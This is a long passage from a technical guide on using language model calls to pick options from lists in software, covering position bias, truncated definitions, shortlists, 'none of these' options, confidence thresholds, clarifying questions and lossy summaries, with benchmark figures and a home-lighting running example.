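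The same formula fits Jev's measured results well. Starting from 0.990 with five options, it gives 0.975, 0.957 and 0.919 for the longer lists when c = 0.6. But this c was chosen to fit those results, so the match doesn't show that the formula could have predicted them.

For the strongest models, the decline can be very small. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that, in one of its two test conditions, Gemini-3-Pro-preview's accuracy was 0.9998 with 4 options and 0.9898 with 100. The paper used 1,000 trials for each list length.

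### A few close rivals do most of the damage

How close the closest wrong option is matters more than the number of options. Khan and colleagues also tested each right option against each wrong option in a separate two-way choice. The strength of the strongest wrong option predicted errors on the full list better than the number of wrong options that could beat the right one. On a list of 12 support topics, a tenth of the pairs accounted for 32% of the errors in two-way choices in one version of Laya and 43% in another. A developer who finds those pairs can rewrite the definitions of their options without changing the rest of the list.

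Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found a similar pattern in Jev. On their shortest lists, which contained only the right intent and the wrong one Jev was most likely to choose, Jev was right 85.3% of the time. Adding 253 labels from unrelated fields lowered this to 81.4%, so the one likely wrong intent caused far more errors than all the added labels together.

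Oddly, unrelated labels did more harm than related ones. When the researchers filled the list with other intents from the same dataset first, having 255 options lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Removing options that can't apply is therefore worthwhile, even if they look too different to confuse anyone. For example, the list for a call that chooses a light can leave out the building's printers and window blinds.

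Adding a duplicate option that paraphrased the tempting wrong answer changed Jev's top choice for 15% of the banking requests, compared with 5 to 6% for other kinds of added option. If two entries lead to the same action, the program should merge them before the call.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, as the semantic join described earlier does, prevents options from influencing each other. But when Rajput and colleagues took the option with the highest probability of "yes", Jev's accuracy was 8.7 points lower than when it chose from the list. With 128 options, it scored 69.3% instead of 84.9%. A model that is given one option at a time can't compare it with the others, so it can tell that a lamp is near a sofa but not that another lamp is nearer.

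### When the definitions don't fit

The English version of Laya scored 0.852 with 20 options but 0.020 with 50 because it allows only 192 tokens for the question's instruction and all the options. The 50 options needed 302, so the software shortened each one until only a key such as `o12` was left. With no definitions to compare, Laya chose mainly by position, and 83.7% of its answers came from the first fifth of the list. With 150 options, some did not fit within the total input limit, so the software rejected the request.

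The refusal is the better failure, since the program can detect it. With 50 options, the replies were valid and almost all wrong.

Khan and colleagues show how easily shortened options can go unnoticed. They gave Laya 24 options with meaningless names and definitions of 28 to 34 tokens, with the informative words at the end, where the software cut them off. Two versions of Laya scored 4.9% and 4.1%, while guessing would score 4.2%. Laya's software shows a warning about shortened options only when two of them become identical. The names still differed, so no warning appeared on any question. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the scores to 16.7% and 38.2%.

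A developer should count the tokens in the longest request the program can produce and check it against every limit that applies, including any separate limit for the options. It also helps to start each option's description with the fact that distinguishes it from the others. For example, "Next to the lounge sofa: a tall standing lamp with a brass foot" is still useful if the software cuts off the end.

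### The order of the options

In 2023, researchers found that language models often changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were in a different order. Zheng and colleagues traced much of this effect to a preference for particular option letters, such as A, regardless of the option's text. Today's models are much stronger but still have this problem.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, shuffled the options once for each question and counted how many answers changed. Jev, Mercury Decide and GPT-6 Luna are commercial models, and Qwen3-8B is a small open one:

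| Model | Banking requests, 20 options | Newsgroup posts, 20 options | Exam questions, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Mercury Decide | 3.7% | 5.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.9% | 6.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 18.7% | 44.4% |

Some of Jev's changes are ordinary variation between identical requests, but GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer whenever the researchers repeated a request. The exam questions have fewer options but much higher rates, so the length of the list isn't the only cause. The order of the options matters most when a model is unsure. For Qwen3-8B on the banking requests, the rate rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20, as the model became unsure about more of the questions.

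The direction of the bias depends on the model. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes a test with 2,795 requests, each with one suitable tool in a list of ten tools followed by "None". Moving the suitable tool from first place to tenth, while keeping the other nine in the same order, lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API from 0.80 to 0.67 but raised Jev's from 0.78 to 0.80. Moving the most common options to the top may therefore help one model and slightly hinder another.

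An option's position in the list can decide the answer when the options are nearly the same. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested how agents choose between tools that can do the same job. In some comparisons between two tools for placing an order that differed only in the tool or server name, all five models picked the tool listed first in 92 to 100% of trials.

The order of the options can change a model's individual answers even when its accuracy stays the same. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answers to a law school admission test made no significant difference to any model's score. Yet the small models changed 25 to 30% of their answers, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The frontier models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of theirs. According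 to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), larger models have less position bias, and examples with worked reasoning in the prompt also reduce it.

In a real program, the order of the options is often arbitrary. For example, a database may return lights in the order they were installed, so replacing a broken lamp can move its entry to the end of the list and change the model's answers to requests about other lamps.

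### Shuffling and averaging

The simplest response to position bias is to shuffle the list before each call, so that the same option isn't always at a disadvantage. Shuffling doesn't improve average accuracy, and it makes errors hard to reproduce unless the program logs the order it used.

Averaging costs more but can correct errors. The program asks the same question with the options in several orders and averages each option's probability. Using every possible order would remove the effect of order completely, but while four lights have 24 orders, 12 lights have 479,001,600. A common compromise is to use only the rotations:

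```
order 1:  floor lamp, ceiling light, desk lamp, hall light
order 2:  ceiling light, desk lamp, hall light, floor lamp
order 3:  desk lamp, hall light, floor lamp, ceiling light
order 4:  hall light, floor lamp, ceiling light, desk lamp
```

Each light now appears once in every position. With K options, this takes K calls with K definitions each, so the amount of text grows with the square of K. For a list of 150 intents, Jev's price would rise from 11 cents to about $16 per thousand requests.

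In tests by Huang and colleagues, averaging over rotations raised GPT-6 Luna's mean accuracy on five datasets from 75.4% to 77.2% and halved the share of answers that changed after a shuffle, from 13.2% to 6.6%. Some answers still change because rotation keeps the options in the same cyclic order. If the desk lamp follows the ceiling light in the original list, it does so in every rotation except the one that starts with the desk lamp. A different starting order would therefore produce a different set of rotations.

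Smaller gains are also common. Khan and colleagues averaged Laya's answers over up to ten random orders of the options and gained at most 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that picked the last of four answers for 22 of 50 test questions. On a separate set of questions, asking each one with the answers in three different orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 0.854 to 0.902, a gain of two answers.

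Huang and colleagues propose a method called Runoff that needs less computation. The model first considers each option separately, so order doesn't matter, and the few most likely options are kept. It then compares only those, using every rotation of their order. If four of 20 options remain, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 definitions instead of 20² = 400. On 20 banking intents, this took Qwen3-8B 77 milliseconds instead of 308.

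With the two open models in the main test, shuffling the input never changed Runoff's answers. Its average accuracy with 20 options was 73.8%, compared with 74.5% for full averaging and 73.0% for a single call. On exam questions it did up to three points worse than full averaging, mainly because the right answer was more often eliminated before the final round.

### Retrieving a shortlist

A program can also narrow the list before it calls the model. A cheap first step, such as embedding similarity, retrieves the 10 or 20 most likely options, and the model chooses among them. The accuracy of the whole process is

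```
accuracy = P(right option is on the shortlist)
           × P(model picks it, given that it is there)
```

If the retriever includes the right option 97% of the time and the model then picks it 96% of the time, overall accuracy is 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.93. A shortlist improves accuracy only if this product is higher than the model's accuracy on the full list. In this example, a shortlist would raise accuracy if the model scored 0.91 on the full list but lower it if the model scored 0.94.

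Jev scored 0.913 on the 150 intents and 0.975 with 20 of them. To match the full-list score, a retriever that produces a 20-item shortlist would have to include the right intent in at least 0.913 / 0.975 = 93.6% of cases. In practice it would need to do better, because a retriever selects the intents most similar to the request, and these are harder to rule out than the random wrong intents Rafe and Das used in their short lists.

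That may be why Khan and colleagues gained so little from shortlists. They shortlisted the options Laya scored highest, then had Laya choose again. Laya was right 96 to 99% of the time with two random options, but the best shortlist for each test added only 0 to 2.6 points, and no gain was clearly above chance.

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right option, but it brings back the problems of the long list. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a retriever that returned 100 items nearly always included the relevant ones, but the model was 10 to 16 points less accurate than with 10 items and used ten times as many tokens. A developer should log separately how often the shortlist contains the right option and how often the model picks it when it is there, because a better model won't help if the right option is often missing from the shortlist.

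A shortlist can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Sending 20 definitions instead of 150 costs a fraction as much. If the model has a small input limit, a shortlist may be the only way to include definitions without shortening them.

### Choosing in two stages

Many long lists have a natural hierarchy, but matching one level at a time made nearly every model perform worse in the one careful comparison available. With a list of 150 lights, for example, the program would ask the model for the room first and then for a light in that room, so that the model never has to compare all 150 at once.

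CLINC-150 divides its 150 intents into 10 domains of 15. Rafe and Das asked each decision model for the domain, and then for the intent with only the right domain's 15 options on the list. They counted a request as correct only if both answers were right, since a program that picks the wrong domain never gets to offer the right intent. Jev's accuracy fell from 0.913 to 0.673:

```
domain correct                            0.703
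intent correct, given a correct domain    0.673 / 0.703 = 0.957
both correct                              0.703 × 0.957 = 0.673
```

Choosing an intent within a domain was easy, but choosing the domain first was harder than choosing among all 150 intents directly. A specific option often resembles the request more closely than a broad category does. For example, "the lamp by the sofa" is much closer to "the standing lamp next to the lounge sofa" than to "third floor, east wing". Jev would have needed to choose the right domain about 95% of the time to match its score on the full list.

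Kev-9B fell from 0.850 to 0.602 and decider-2b from 0.860 to 0.518. Only the multilingual version of Laya rose, from 0.005 to 0.302, because it couldn't fit the full list into its input. Two stages make sense when the full list doesn't fit, or when code can settle the first stage. For example, if a sensor reports that the user is in the lounge and the user says "this lamp", the program doesn't need a model call to identify the room.

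If a model does have to choose the category, the program can keep several categories as candidates. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to assign codes from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, to short Russian diagnoses. The first classifier predicts the code's first letter, and was right for only 77.5% of the diagnoses. Yet a shortlist of ten codes contained the right one 93.05% of the time, which was possible only because the shortlist could include codes under several letters.

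### Medical and occupational codes

This medical system is also a good test of the shortlist formula on a real list, with 637 different codes in its training data. When the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B chose from the ten candidates, it was right for 80.41% of all diagnoses. The correct code was among the candidates for 93.05% of diagnoses, so the model picked it in 86.4% of the cases where it was available.

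GPT-5.6-Sol did about as well without a list, at 81.01%. The most accurate method, at 83.19%, called Qwen for 32% of the diagnoses and relied on trained classifiers for the rest. Calling Qwen for every diagnosis was less accurate, presumably because it sometimes replaced a correct first choice with a wrong one.

Those codes have three characters. The full American version of ICD-10 has about 70,000 longer ones, and models are much less reliable at writing these from memory. In a test in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could ask unlimited questions of a simulated informant that had the right codes and their official descriptions but couldn't reveal the codes. On one set of notes, the model still reached an F1 of only 44 out of 100, because it often turned a description into a code that was close but wrong. It is safer to have the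 model choose a description and the program look up the code.

Training helps a model assign such codes, but the model still does worse on exact codes than on broad categories. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3-70B on synthetic medical notes raised its F1 for exact codes from 0.180 to 0.704. The trained model reached 0.864 for broad categories.

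Another approach is to let the model write a code and correct it afterwards. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) does this with more than a thousand US occupation codes. If the model returns a code that isn't on the current official list, the program looks for its replacement in tables that connect older versions of the list to the current one. This catches outdated codes, but it doesn't catch a valid code for the wrong job.

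Occupational coding also shows how errors accumulate over several steps. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, matched 36,062 job descriptions to the international occupation list ISCO-88. An embedding search retrieved 30 candidates, Qwen3-14B reduced them to five, and the same model then picked one. The system repeated the last two steps five times and took a majority vote, so these shares are approximate:

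```
right code among the 30 retrieved        0.878
still there among the best five          0.694 / 0.878 = 0.79
picked from those five                   0.426 / 0.694 = 0.61
final accuracy                           0.878 × 0.79 × 0.61 ≈ 0.42
```

The system's final accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 18 to 26% for older coding tools on the same data. Human coders at different centres agreed with each other in only 51 to 56% of cases. The system got the code's first digit, which stands for a broad group of occupations, right 70.7% of the time.

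Many of the remaining errors are between similar options. Langezaal and colleagues found that the system coded only 2.3% of bookkeepers correctly and put 55.5% under "Accounting and Bookkeeping Clerks". ISCO-88 separates these two occupations by skill level, which people rarely mention when they describe their job. Changing the shortlist can't supply the skill level, so the program would have to ask the user for it.

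## When no option fits, or several do

A person's words may match no option or several, whether the list has four lights or hundreds of occupations. A guest might ask the home program for "the bedroom lamp" when none of the four lights is in the bedroom. The user might ask for "the living room light", which could mean the ceiling light or the floor lamp.

In a *forced choice*, the call has to return one of the listed options. The option probabilities for the two requests might look like this:

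| Option | "the bedroom lamp" | "the living room light" |
|---|---|---|
| `living_floor_lamp` | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| `living_ceiling` | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| `study_desk_lamp` | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| `hall_light` | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The program turns on the desk lamp for the guest, which is certainly wrong, and the ceiling light for the user, which is probably right. Yet the two choices have almost the same probability. As with the lamp on the balcony earlier, the model has to choose a light, so its choice doesn't show that none fits the guest's request.

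A `none` option solves the problem when no light fits the request, but not when two lights fit, because `none` would then be false. The program should also reply differently in each case, with "There's no lamp in the bedroom" when nothing fits and "The ceiling light or the floor lamp?" when both do.

### What models did in 2024

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) reports a test of what models do when the right answer is missing, using 1,000 questions from bank customers. With all 77 intents on the list, GPT-4 picked the right one 69.4% of the time. When the researchers replaced the right intent for each question with "none-of-them", GPT-4 chose that option only 1.83% of the time. When "none-of-them" appeared in the instructions instead of on the list, GPT-4 chose it 6.17% of the time.

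Some of these banking intents overlap, so a person might also have accepted one of the remaining ones. The study has no human results for this task. On easy reading questions with four answers, GPT-4 did much better and chose "none-of-them" 80.17% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

A model might also pick a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to answer the question. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ruled this out by keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly with the options in every order. They then replaced the right answer with meaningless text and told the model it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply about 60% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 33%. In most of the remaining cases, GPT-4o must have picked an answer it had not chosen in any earlier round.

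Wang and colleagues suggest that a model picks the least wrong option without establishing that it is right. In another of their tests, GPT-4o judged the wrong answers one at a time and still accepted 27% of them on general questions and 20% on medical ones.

Small open models of that generation still do badly in recent tests. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 3.2% of questions whose correct answer was "None of the Above". It usually chose a well-known name instead. The best current models do far better, but two studies from October 2026 show large differences between models that a developer might use.

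### Requests for devices that don't exist

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested nine models on 280 cases from Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system. Its five kinds of call identify the type of request, choose a management action, turn a request into device commands, plan an automation and write code for it. The cases come from two real installations, a household and an office, with different devices.

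The third kind of call works much like the lamp call. The model receives the user's words and a list of every device at the site, which takes more than 20,000 tokens. It returns a list of commands, or an empty list if it shouldn't do anything. There were 116 such cases, and in 39 of them the user asked for a device that the site didn't have. Any command that the user hadn't asked for counted as a failure.

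The published rates and scores work out to these counts for six of the models:

| Model | Impossible requests acted on (of 39) | Possible requests handled correctly (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 26 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 20 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 34 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 76 |

Gemma4 E2B acted on 87.2% of the impossible requests. Qwen3.5 4B acted on none, but it also returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible ones. A developer who saw only their overall scores, 56.0% and 50.9%, might think the two models behaved alike. The smallest Qwen model returned an empty list for every request, so it handled all the impossible ones correctly.

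The 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5 failed in opposite ways, so size alone doesn't predict the direction of the error. A developer can avoid both problems without a frontier model. Gemma4 12B, which ran on the researchers' own hardware, got 111 of the 116 cases right.

The paper describes all 39 impossible requests as naming a device that only the other site owned, but its breakdown by type puts only seven in that group. Twelve used a plausible name for an absent device, and 20 asked for something else that the site lacked. Gemma4 E2B acted on all 12 requests with a plausible name. "The bedroom lamp" is the same kind of request, because it sounds like it belongs on a list that contains `study_desk_lamp`.

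The nine models issued 70 commands in response to impossible requests, and 53 named a real device at the site. Constrained decoding would have allowed all 53. It would have blocked the invented names in the other 17, but unless the model could return an empty list, it would have had to choose a real device instead. That would be worse, since a command for an invented device doesn't turn anything on.

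At least 60 of the 70 commands must have come from Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 2B, because each issued at least one command for every impossible request it acted on. The figure of 53 therefore mainly reflects the failures of two small models. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided this error here, but when planning automations it rejected only one of five that the site couldn't support, while Gemma4 E4B rejected all five. With so few cases, this shows only that a model can avoid the error in one kind of call and still make it in another.

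The benchmark also includes eight descriptions like "the lamp on the small table", which are close to "the lamp by the sofa". Claude Sonnet 5 got all eight right, Claude Haiku 4.5 got five and Qwen3.5 4B got three. A model that handles device names well may still fail when users describe a device in their own words.

### Out-of-scope requests and the confidence threshold

A program can take no action when the highest option probability is below a threshold. Rafe and Das tested whether this also stops out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the options. They added 200 of these to the 600 valid CLINC-150 requests and gave every model the same 150 intents. Without a threshold or an option for declining, a program would send all 200 out-of-scope requests to a handler.

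The researchers set each model's threshold to keep the error rate near 5% among the valid requests that the program answered. At this threshold, Jev answered 92% of the valid requests but also accepted 31% of the out-of-scope ones. It accepted 62 out-of-scope requests and sent about 26 valid ones to the wrong handler, so most of the wrong actions came from requests that the threshold wasn't designed to catch.

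Jev tends to be less confident about out-of-scope requests. In a random pair of one valid and one out-of-scope request, the valid one has the higher top probability about 92% of the time. But the researchers chose the threshold based on errors on valid requests, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many out-of-scope requests get through.

They then added an option called "out of scope". Jev chose it for 117 of the 200 out-of-scope requests. The threshold stopped another 44, and the remaining 39 still reached a handler, so the accepted share of out-of-scope requests fell from 0.310 to 0.195. Jev chose the new option for only 0.003 of the valid requests, so adding it did almost no harm.

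Models differed widely in how often they chose this option:

| Model | Chose the option when out of scope | Chose it for a valid request | Out-of-scope accepted without the option | Out-of-scope accepted with it | Valid requests answered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, option probabilities | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0.165 | 0.035 | 0.837 |
| Kev-9B | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.610 |
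| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 0.715 | 0.003 | 0.330 | 0.170 | 0.945 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.645 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.657 |
| Jev | 0.585 | 0.003 | 0.310 | 0.195 | 0.925 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.255 | 0.185 | 0.780 |
| decider-2b | 0.130 | 0.000 | 0.155 | 0.140 | 0.762 |

The last three columns include the threshold. Kev-9B accepted hardly any out-of-scope requests even without the option, but it also left 39% of the valid ones unanswered. The option helped Qwen3.6-27B most. It made little difference for decider-2b, because the model seldom chose it. Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B also seldom chose it, at most 30% of the time.

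The share of out-of-scope requests accepted also depends on how the program gets the model's probabilities. Without the option, Gemma-4-31B accepted 33.0% of these requests when the program used the probabilities the model wrote in its reply, and 65.5% when the program used the model's token probabilities. On this benchmark, the token probabilities put nearly all the weight on one answer, so a threshold could do little to separate out-of-scope requests from the rest.

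The wording of the out-of-scope option may also affect the result. Rafe and Das cite an evaluation by Deußer and colleagues in which Jev chose such an option for 77.6% of out-of-scope requests instead of 58.5%. They suggest that different wording or a different share of out-of-scope requests could explain the gap.

### Writing the "none of these" option

The simplest remedy is to add a "none of these" option, which needs no extra call. It should be defined as carefully as the other options. Azizi and colleagues found a bias toward specific definitions, so the model may choose a wrong option with a detailed description over a vaguely defined `none`.

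The home program could have two such options:

```
no_such_light:     the user means a particular light that is not listed here,
                   even if a listed light has a similar name
not_about_lights:  the user is not asking for any light
```

"The bedroom lamp" belongs to the first and "turn up the radio" to the second. The program can then tell the guest that no bedroom lamp is listed and send the radio request to another part of the system. Neither option should cover "the living room light". If a definition also mentioned unclear requests, a match to that option wouldn't show whether the program should report a missing light or ask which one the guest meant.

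The prompt that Kasnesis and colleagues tested tells the model to return an empty list if the request "is ambiguous or no device matches". The code that receives an empty list can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't reply properly to either.

A program should be careful about telling users that it can't do something. Schneider and colleagues sorted the utterances their smartwatch assistant had failed to match. Of the 892 that were meant for the assistant, 731 asked for something it could do, 103 asked for something it couldn't, and 58 were too vague or contained several requests. A standard reply of "I can't do that" would have been false for 82% of these utterances.

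These are unusual requests, since the existing software had already handled the easy ones. Speech recognition errors had also changed the words in some of them, such as replacing the German word for "cups" with the one for "buttons". Still, the assistant needs at least four responses. It should ignore speech meant for someone else, retry a request it supports, explain what it can't do, and ask about an unclear request.

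### Asking first whether anything fits

Another design separates the decision to act from the choice of light. One question could be "Does the user mean exactly one of these lights?" and a second could ask which light. The program would use the second answer only if the first was yes. A typed decision model can answer both questions in one request, while a general language model may need two calls.

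Models may detect ambiguity better than their ordinary answers suggest. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked simply to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions.

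Relevant passages made the answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer. Helpful information seems to make a model more likely to answer, even when the information doesn't make clear what the user meant. Something similar could happen if the home program added a detailed description of the living room to its context.

The drawback of the separate question is that most of these models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A home program with this bias would keep asking which light the user meant by "the hall light". If the first question stops a valid request, the request never reaches the second, however good the model is at matching.

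The tested models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest, and answering factual questions is different from matching a phrase to a list. None of the studies here compares a separate first question with a `none` option on the same requests. A developer can start with the `none` option and add the separate question if the program still acts on too many requests it should decline.

### Returning every light that fits

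For "the living room light", the most useful reply from the model is a list of both lights. The code can decide what to do by counting them:

```
candidates = ask_model(phrase, context, lights, return_all_that_fit)

if count(candidates) == 0:
    tell_user("I don't know a light like that.")
else if count(candidates) == 1:
    switch_on(candidates[0])
else:
    ask_user("Which one: " + describe(candidates) + ", or another light?")
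```

The schema must permit an empty list. It also needs a way to distinguish "one of these" from "all of these", since "turn on the living room lights" matches the same two lights but doesn't require a clarifying question. A separate field with the values `one` and `all` would be enough.

A program can also build the list from option probabilities, for example by keeping every light above 0.20. This works for "the living room light" with the forced choice from the beginning of the section. But for "the bedroom lamp", it would keep the desk lamp and the floor lamp, and the guest would have to choose between two wrong lights. The list therefore also needs a `none` option, and the question should let the guest say "another light".

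Wang and colleagues took questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and asked it for every answer that might be right. On general questions where it named more than one, the right answer was among them about 90% of the time, but so was its earlier mistake. The list alone rarely shows which answer is right, but a user who knows what they meant has a good chance of finding it there.

### When to ask the user

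In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied the decision to answer or ask first in conversations where a customer refers to an item in a shop. The model receives a list of items that the customer could mean. It can name one of them, or first ask up to three questions about properties such as brand, price or position. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

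If two jackets are equally likely, guessing earns 0 points on average, while asking one question that identifies the right one and then answering correctly earns 0.9. If only one jacket is possible, asking a question just lowers the score by 0.1.

Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask one in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. Most of its questions were offers to do something, such as add an item to the cart, and very few were about which item the customer meant. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 averaged by a version that never asked questions.

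This result is partly due to the prompt, which introduced the model as a shopping assistant but didn't tell it to identify the item or say that it could ask. Still, the result shows that a developer can't rely on a small model to ask a useful question unless it is told to.

The researchers then trained the same model on examples of when to ask. It learned to ask in every ambiguous case and no others, and scored 0.938. In another version, they left this model unchanged and trained a small component to choose between asking and answering. This version scored 0.940, and over 99% of the component's decisions matched a simple rule of asking whenever more than one candidate remained.

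A program that already has a list of candidates can apply this rule in two lines of code, but getting that list right is the hard part. In this test, the correct candidates came from human annotations, and each clear request had exactly one. The simulated customer also answered every question accurately, whereas a real user may give a vague answer such as "the normal one".

One well-chosen question was enough to resolve about 70% of the ambiguous cases. The best question divides the remaining candidates most evenly. In an office with 12 lamps in three rooms, "Which room?" may reduce the list to four, while "Do you mean the one next to the printer?" will usually remove only one lamp. The code can choose the question if it stores each lamp's room and type. It can then match the user's answer with another model call that offers only the remaining candidates as options.

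### Comparing the costs

The right response depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose that, for the lights, turning on the wrong one costs 5 points and asking a question costs 1. Refusing costs 3 if one of the lights was right, because the user has to try again, and nothing if none was. If p is the probability of the most likely light and p_none is the probability that no light is right, the expected costs are

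```
act:     (1 − p) × 5
ask:     1
refuse:  (1 − p_none) × 3
```

The calculation assumes that a question always settles the matter. With `none` now on the list, the three requests might come out like this:

| Request | p | p_none | Act | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the lamp by the sofa" | 0.95 | 0.02 | **0.25** | 1.00 | 2.94 |
| "the living room light" | 0.57 | 0.01 | 2.15 | **1.00** | 2.97 |
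| "the bedroom lamp" | 0.09 | 0.85 | 4.55 | 1.00 | **0.45** |

The program should turn on the floor lamp for the first request, ask which light the guest means for the second, and answer the third by saying that its list has no bedroom lamp. Asking about the living room light will be unnecessary more than half the time, because the guest more likely means the ceiling light, but it is still better on average than guessing.

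Acting is cheaper than asking when

```
p > 1 − (cost of a question / cost of a wrong action)
```

For the lights, this limit is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If the same program unlocked doors and lost 100 points for opening the wrong one, the limit would be 0.99. In the shopping test, a wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one and asking a question loses 0.1 points, so the limit is 0.95. These limits are useful only if the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

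A program that sorts tickets overnight has nobody to ask, so it has to pass doubtful cases to a person in the morning. The results of Rafe and Das show how this cost can determine which model is better. At the thresholds described above, without the out-of-scope option, the 800 requests would produce these totals:

| Model | Valid requests sent to the wrong handler | Out-of-scope requests sent to a handler | Valid requests left for a person |
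|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 26 | 62 | 48 |
| Kev-9B | 19 | 3 | 234 |

Kev-9B makes 66 fewer wrong decisions but leaves 186 more valid requests for a person to review. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong decision is more than about 2.8 times (186 / 66) as bad as a manual review. With the explicit option, Jev sends only 39 out-of-scope requests to a handler, and this threshold rises to about 4.

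The calculation also depends on the share of requests that are out of scope, which was a quarter in this test. If it were half and the models' rates stayed the same, Kev-9B would be the better choice without the option once a wrong decision cost slightly more than a review.

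## Asking an inline call for a summary or description

The person who reviews the doubtful tickets in the morning may not have time to read each one in full, and a very long ticket may not fit into the next model call. A program can use an inline call to condense the text first. Because the reply is free text, the program can't check it against a list with a test like `reply in lights`, and it can't detect when a fluent summary omits the deciding fact.

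The next step usually receives only the summary. Suppose the home program also handles fault reports, and the user writes:

```
The desk lamp was flickering last week, but it's been fine since I changed
the bulb. Now the lamp by the sofa won't come on at all, even though the app
shows it as on. I've tried another socket.
```

The program makes two calls, and the second is a matching call:

```
summary = ask_model("Summarize this.", report)
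light   = ask_model("Which light is faulty?", summary, lights, or_else = "none")

book_repair(light)
```

The first call returns "Lamp not working", which is true, but two of the four lights are lamps. The second call picks `study_desk_lamp`, and the program books a repair for a lamp that works. The log contains a true summary and a valid option, so a developer who investigates the mistake will probably start by checking the option definitions, which are fine.

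A better model for the second call wouldn't help. Suppose that of 100 fault reports, 45 are about the floor lamp, 30 about the desk lamp, 15 about the ceiling light and 10 about the hall light. If the first call condenses all 75 lamp reports to "Lamp not working", the best the second call can do is to choose the floor lamp every time:

```
best possible accuracy = Σ  P(summary) × P(most common right option | summary)

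                       = 0.75 × 0.60  +  0.15 × 1  +  0.10 × 1  =  0.70
```

The sum is over all distinct summaries. A short summary can still make a real model more accurate by removing irrelevant remarks that would have distracted it. But once two different reports have the same summary, no later step can distinguish them.

### Under-described and over-described replies

An *under-described* reply leaves out the detail that decides the next step. An *over-described* reply adds detail that the source doesn't support or that the next step wrongly treats as fact. Option definitions can have similar faults, but a developer can reread four definitions before release, while the program may produce a summary when nobody is there to check it.

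These are some possible summaries of the fault report:

| Summary | Fault | What the next step may do |
|---|---|---|
| "Lamp not working." | under-described | pick either lamp |
| "The lamp by the sofa has a broken switch." | over-described: the user gave no cause | send the right lamp a part it doesn't need |
| "The desk lamp flickers and the sofa lamp is dead." | over-described: the flickering has stopped | book two repairs |
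| "The lamps in this house are unreliable." | both | replace all the lamps, or none |
| "The lamp by the sofa won't come on. The desk lamp works." | none | pick the floor lamp |

The fourth summary is an *overgeneralization*, a claim that covers more cases or a longer time than the source does. It makes a claim about every lamp in the house based on one dead lamp and one old bulb, and it leaves out which lamp needs attention.

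Sometimes the extra detail is in the source, but in another form. If the user had added "my brother thinks it's the wiring", the summary might read "wiring fault in living room". This presents the brother's guess as a finding, even though he may never have looked at the lamp, and the next call could reasonably send an electrician.

How much detail a summary needs depends on what the next step has to decide. "Lamp not working" would be enough if the next call only had to choose between a technical queue and a billing queue. Adding an option to that call can make summaries that used to be adequate too vague.

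### Rewriting the request

"Summarize this" doesn't specify who will read the summary or why, so the model has to infer both. If it writes for a reader who wants the gist, it keeps the broken lamp and drops the sofa. If it writes for a reader who wants a complete account, it may add a cause or a recommendation that the user never gave. The same request can therefore produce omissions for one report and additions for another, or both in one reply.

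Asking for a "brief" or "detailed" summary doesn't settle the matter. A brief one has less room for invention but also less for the sofa, while a detailed one may use the extra space for the wrong things. The request has to name the facts that matter:

```
Reader:    a program that cannot see the original message
Decision:  which light needs a repair, and how urgently
Include:   - every light the user mentions, in the user's own words
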